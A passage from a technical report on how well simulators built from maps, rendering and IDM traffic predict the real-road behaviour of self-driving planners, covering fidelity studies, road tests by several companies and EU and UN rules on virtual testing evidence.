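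Ego2Flow's average error is 9.3% lower than Cam2Sim's, but its plans end up farther from the originals. Its lead also depends on Miami, where Cam2Sim did badly. Over the other five cities, Cam2Sim's average error is 0.67 m and Ego2Flow's is 0.74 m. Cam2Sim uses Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds the look of a recorded street from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. Ego2Flow uses CARLA's ordinary graphics, so coming this close is rather impressive.

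It is harder to say whether 0.80 m is good enough, because the measure does not separate errors along the road from sideways errors. A car at 10 m/s covers 50 m in five seconds, so a final error of 2.14 m along the road means arriving about a fifth of a second early or late. The same error sideways could put the car in the next lane. Some of the difference may also come from OneVL being sensitive to small changes. Comparing its plans on two real recordings of nearly the same scene would help show how much.

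The result is only partly encouraging for simulators built from public maps. The test compares images from streets where Argoverse 2 supplied the lanes, so it does not measure errors on the surrounding OpenStreetMap roads. CARLA's own Digital Twin Tool, which generates towns from OpenStreetMap, is probably closer to what a builder without recordings could use. On scenes from that tool, OneVL's plans differed by 1.08 m on average and 2.87 m after five seconds.

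*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a much closer match with a world model, a video generator that produces what the car's camera would see next. When a planner received the generated version of a real frame, its four-second plan ended a median of 0.15 m from where its plan for the real frame ended, and it made the same go-or-stop decision on 99.0% of frames. As a further check, the recorded human path completed all 90 test events in the simulation.

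These figures are not directly comparable with Ego2Flow's because they come from a different planner, a shorter plan and a median instead of a mean. The remaining 1% could also matter, because the planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds and a 1% disagreement would change roughly one decision per minute. Most of these changes may be harmless differences in timing, but some could affect whether the car goes at a junction. The simulation also does not test how other road users would respond, because they repeat their recorded movements.

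Other vehicles are hard to render convincingly once they leave their recorded paths, because the camera view then includes sides of them that nobody filmed. *RECAST* (2026) tested a camera-based planner while another car cut in, approached from the opposite direction or stood facing it. The same planner had different outcomes depending on the method used to render that car. A crash in such a simulator may therefore result from a distorted image rather than bad planning.

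Comparing paired images also doesn't measure how a planner affects the cars around it. Dong and colleagues studied this separately on their maps by letting one driving policy control either every car or about 30% of the trips. They scored the traffic as a whole from 0 to 100 on delay, safety, steadiness and energy use. An IDM controller scored 72, while the three policies that drive from camera images scored 54, 49 and 37.

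The IDM controller has an advantage in this comparison because the simulator gives it exact positions, so it does not have to recognise anything. The comparison still shows why a planner that completes its own trip safely may be bad for traffic. But the researchers did not compare the simulated jams with real ones, so this ranking, too, is only a simulation result.

### When another simulator is the yardstick

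Some results that look like validation compare one simulator with another. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, wanted a cheaper substitute for closed-loop tests. Their method first scores the planner's four-second plan from a real recorded moment. It then scores the planner again from several nearby positions where it might have ended up, using images rendered in advance. The weight of each position depends on its distance d from the end of the first plan:

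weight = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

With the default setting of σ² = 0.1 and distances in metres, a position half a metre from the endpoint counts 0.29 times as much as one exactly at the endpoint, and a position one metre away counts less than a hundredth as much. A planner that drifts towards the kerb is therefore tested on whether it can recover from there, while its behaviour from positions it is unlikely to reach hardly matters.

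Across 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned, pseudo-simulation explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best open-loop method. It also needs about a sixth as many interactions with the simulator, which saves developers computing time.

However, the closed-loop scores came from nuPlan, not from driving on real roads. Both pseudo-simulation and nuPlan with reactive traffic use a bicycle model for the ego vehicle and IDM for the other cars. If IDM cars yield too readily, the two sets of scores can agree perfectly and both be wrong. The 83 planners also received exact object positions, so the correlation does not test the rendered images. Many of the planners were weak, including ten that follow simple constant motions. Predicting that these will score below a good planner is easier than predicting which of two good planners will do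 better.

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared open-loop with closed-loop scores across several simulators and found that agreement fell sharply once a simulation lasted longer than the planner's planning horizon. They attribute some of the drop to unfamiliar images, a problem that a correction step largely fixed. They think the deeper cause is that training rewards a complete planned path, as if the car would follow it to the end and nobody would react.

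Adjusting the planners during the test improved their closed-loop results by up to 22%, but this improvement was also measured in simulation. A real trip lasts many minutes, far longer than the tests behind most published scores, and BridgeSim's results give a reason to doubt that agreement seen in short tests will hold on longer drives.

The phrase "real-world" can cause similar confusion. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) describes a "zero-shot real-world" evaluation of a policy trained on 22 short stretches of US highway. The test uses 512 recorded ten-second highway scenes, each with a lane change. It is a fair test of how the policy handles unfamiliar roads and traffic situations, and the policy did much better than an earlier self-play method. But the test involved no physical car, so it could not reveal errors in the vehicle model or in perception.

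### Early drives in real cars

*Urban Driver* (Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that was trained in simulation and then tested in a real car. nuPlan's UrbanDriver is based on this planner. The team built the simulator from 100 hours of recorded driving in Palo Alto, and the other road users in it repeated their recorded movements. The planner then drove a Ford Fusion on a private test track that was not in its training data. The team included other road users and staged difficult situations. In one, the car stopped at a red light and crossed the junction when the light turned green.

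The paper describes these drives with pictures and video, but gives no distance or number of interventions. Its main measure is called "Interventions per 1000 Miles", but it counts failures in simulation. The planner had 260 of these failures, which were either collisions or departures of more than 2 m from the human's path. About 101 were collisions from behind, and some of those must have happened because replayed cars could not brake. A safety driver on a real road would probably have intervened at a quite different rate.

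*Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data* (Stoll, Mazzola and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the method this report examines. The researchers, working at Bosch, trained a planner on about 3,000 simulated drives over real maps of three roundabouts and some rural roads. IDM, with extra rules for giving way in roundabouts, controlled both the surrounding traffic and the example driver that the planner imitated. They could generate all the data within hours on an ordinary computer.

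The planner then drove a test vehicle on public roads around Renningen in Germany, using a detailed map and the car's own object detection. In ordinary drives with little other traffic, it reached its goal safely more than nine times out of ten. When the team added cars ahead or priority vehicles in the roundabout, it completed about nine in ten drives without human intervention. The paper does not give the number of drives, so these rates are rough. The team left out the usual safety checks to expose the planner's mistakes.

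The failures during development are more instructive than the final rates. Early versions reacted wrongly to parked cars in a nearby car park, because the simulator had never placed a vehicle off the road. They also handled vehicles of unfamiliar sizes poorly. Both faults appeared only in the real car, because the simulated tests had the same gaps as the simulated training. The team fixed them by placing parked cars beside the simulated roads and varying the length and width of the simulated vehicles.

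Simulation results also failed to predict how detailed the planner's picture of its surroundings should be. An automatic search in the simulator suggested that a picture four times coarser would work, but on the road the finer picture gave smoother driving and a more comfortable distance to the car ahead. Stoll and colleagues conclude that a simple simulator can stand in for the road if developers keep driving the real car and adding what they find. Their result therefore supports using simple maps and IDM traffic for a narrow task, with repeated correction from road driving. A planner trained once in a converted town and then put on the street would lack that correction.

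### Road tests since 2025

Self-play policies have now also driven on public roads. *DriveZero* reports that Xiaomi deployed its planner, DriveRL, in a small fleet that drove in dense traffic on an urban road. Xiaomi took starting scenes and goals for training from its driving logs, but did not train the policy to imitate the logged drivers.

To prepare the policy for imperfect perception, Xiaomi trained it mostly on carefully labelled positions but mixed in what the car's own sensors had reported, including their errors. On the road, one module detects other road users, another draws the nearby lanes from sensor data, and the navigation system supplies points to aim for, so DriveRL does not rely on a surveyed map while driving. This suggests that a policy trained on OpenStreetMap lanes could also take its lanes from sensors, although nobody has tested whether it would cope with the difference.

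The account of the road test shows that a policy trained partly by self-play can drive a real car through heavy traffic. It gives no distance, number of interventions or comparison with the policy's scores in simulation, so it remains unknown how often the policy fails in such traffic and whether its high nuPlan scores predicted its performance there.

The best-designed comparison involves a planner that did not learn in simulation. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested several planners from Motional in large-scale simulations and on more than 500 miles of public road in and around Las Vegas. The tests included dense urban traffic, cut-ins and traffic lights. Their own planner searches possible action sequences for a set of safe trajectories, then a neural network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving picks the most human-like one.

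TreeIRL achieved the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and human-likeness. Tomov and colleagues ran the planners both in simulation and on real roads, so their study can show whether a simulated ranking holds in real driving. But the planners only followed their lane and controlled their speed, so the results don't cover merging or choosing a gap. Tomov and colleagues also warn that a planner trained among simple reactive cars can learn to ignore the risk of being hit from behind, while one trained among replayed cars can become too cautious about it. A road test limited to lane following can reveal part of this problem, such as how hard a planner brakes, but not whether it cuts in too closely.

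Five hundred miles is also too short to compare rare failures. Suppose a simulator predicts that a planner will need one intervention every 100 miles, or five in 500 miles. If the true rate is twice as high, the expected number is ten. Seven interventions would be about equally likely under either rate, so that result would not show whether the simulator was correct or wrong by a factor of two. Crash rates are far harder to compare, because even 500 miles without a crash would be compatible with a rate of one every 170 miles or so, about 3,000 times the rate for human drivers in the United States.

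Continuous measurements need less driving because every merge yields a gap size and every approach to a junction yields a braking rate. A few hundred miles can therefore show whether the planner keeps the same distances on the road as in the simulator. A clear disagreement would show that the simulator is wrong, though agreement would not prove that the planner is safe.

Other groups are still preparing to test on real roads. Sisask and colleagues built some limits of their real car into the Tartu simulator. The car's perception system does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so the policy does not receive that information in training either. They also had to limit tyre grip and vary it at random after early policies took sharp bends at impossible speeds.

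TerraZero's developers likewise leave driving a physical vehicle to future work. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues write that randomising vehicle properties does not fully close the gap in tyre friction, suspension and air resistance. Feng, Sun and colleagues tested a real car among virtual traffic on a track, which is one way to study this gap separately. The car's tyres and brakes are real but the other traffic is simulated, so any difference from pure simulation must come from the vehicle or its control system.

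*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) studies the shift from exact simulated positions to what a car can perceive. It trains policies first on a perfect overhead view of the road and then on a degraded one. After the switch, one policy's collision rate in training fell to between 0.31 and 0.48, but the policy was also driving much more cautiously and covering far less ground, so the lower rate alone doesn't show that it drove better. Comparisons between a simulator and the road therefore need to report how far the policy drove as well as how often it collided.

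Companies that sell self-driving systems make larger claims with less detail. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* says the company trains its self-driving trucks with self-play, in addition to more than 7 million miles of recorded expert driving. In some simulated scenes, 60% of the vehicles try to change lanes at once. The company writes that its system's safety is "moving beyond human capability", but gives no road-test figures to support this. A separate safety layer checks the planned paths for collisions, so even a good road record would not show how much self-play had contributed.

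### What regulators ask of virtual tests

Regulators accept that manufacturers cannot stage every dangerous situation on a real road, but they want proof that a simulator is suitable for how it is used. EU Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, allows simulation as part of the evidence for approving fully automated vehicles if the manufacturer can show that the whole chain of simulation tools is credible. The assessment covers capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose.

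The manufacturer must document the models, their assumptions and the data behind them. It must check that the software computes what it should, study how sensitive the results are to uncertain inputs, and then compare simulated results with physical tests, using measures that suit the purpose. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, similarly requires a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show that the tool is valid for the scenario concerned and that its results correlate with physical tests.

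Because validation depends on purpose, good GEH values for a town converted from OpenStreetMap could support a claim about congestion, but not a claim that a planner merges safely. To show safe merging, the manufacturer would need evidence on the gaps real drivers leave, how they respond when a car moves in front of them, and how the vehicle brakes. It would also have to show that errors in the converted lanes do not change the outcome, for example by repeating the tests with lanes half a metre narrower or stop lines moved a few metres. A high score on Val14 or a strong correlation with nuPlan would not meet this requirement, because neither includes a physical test.
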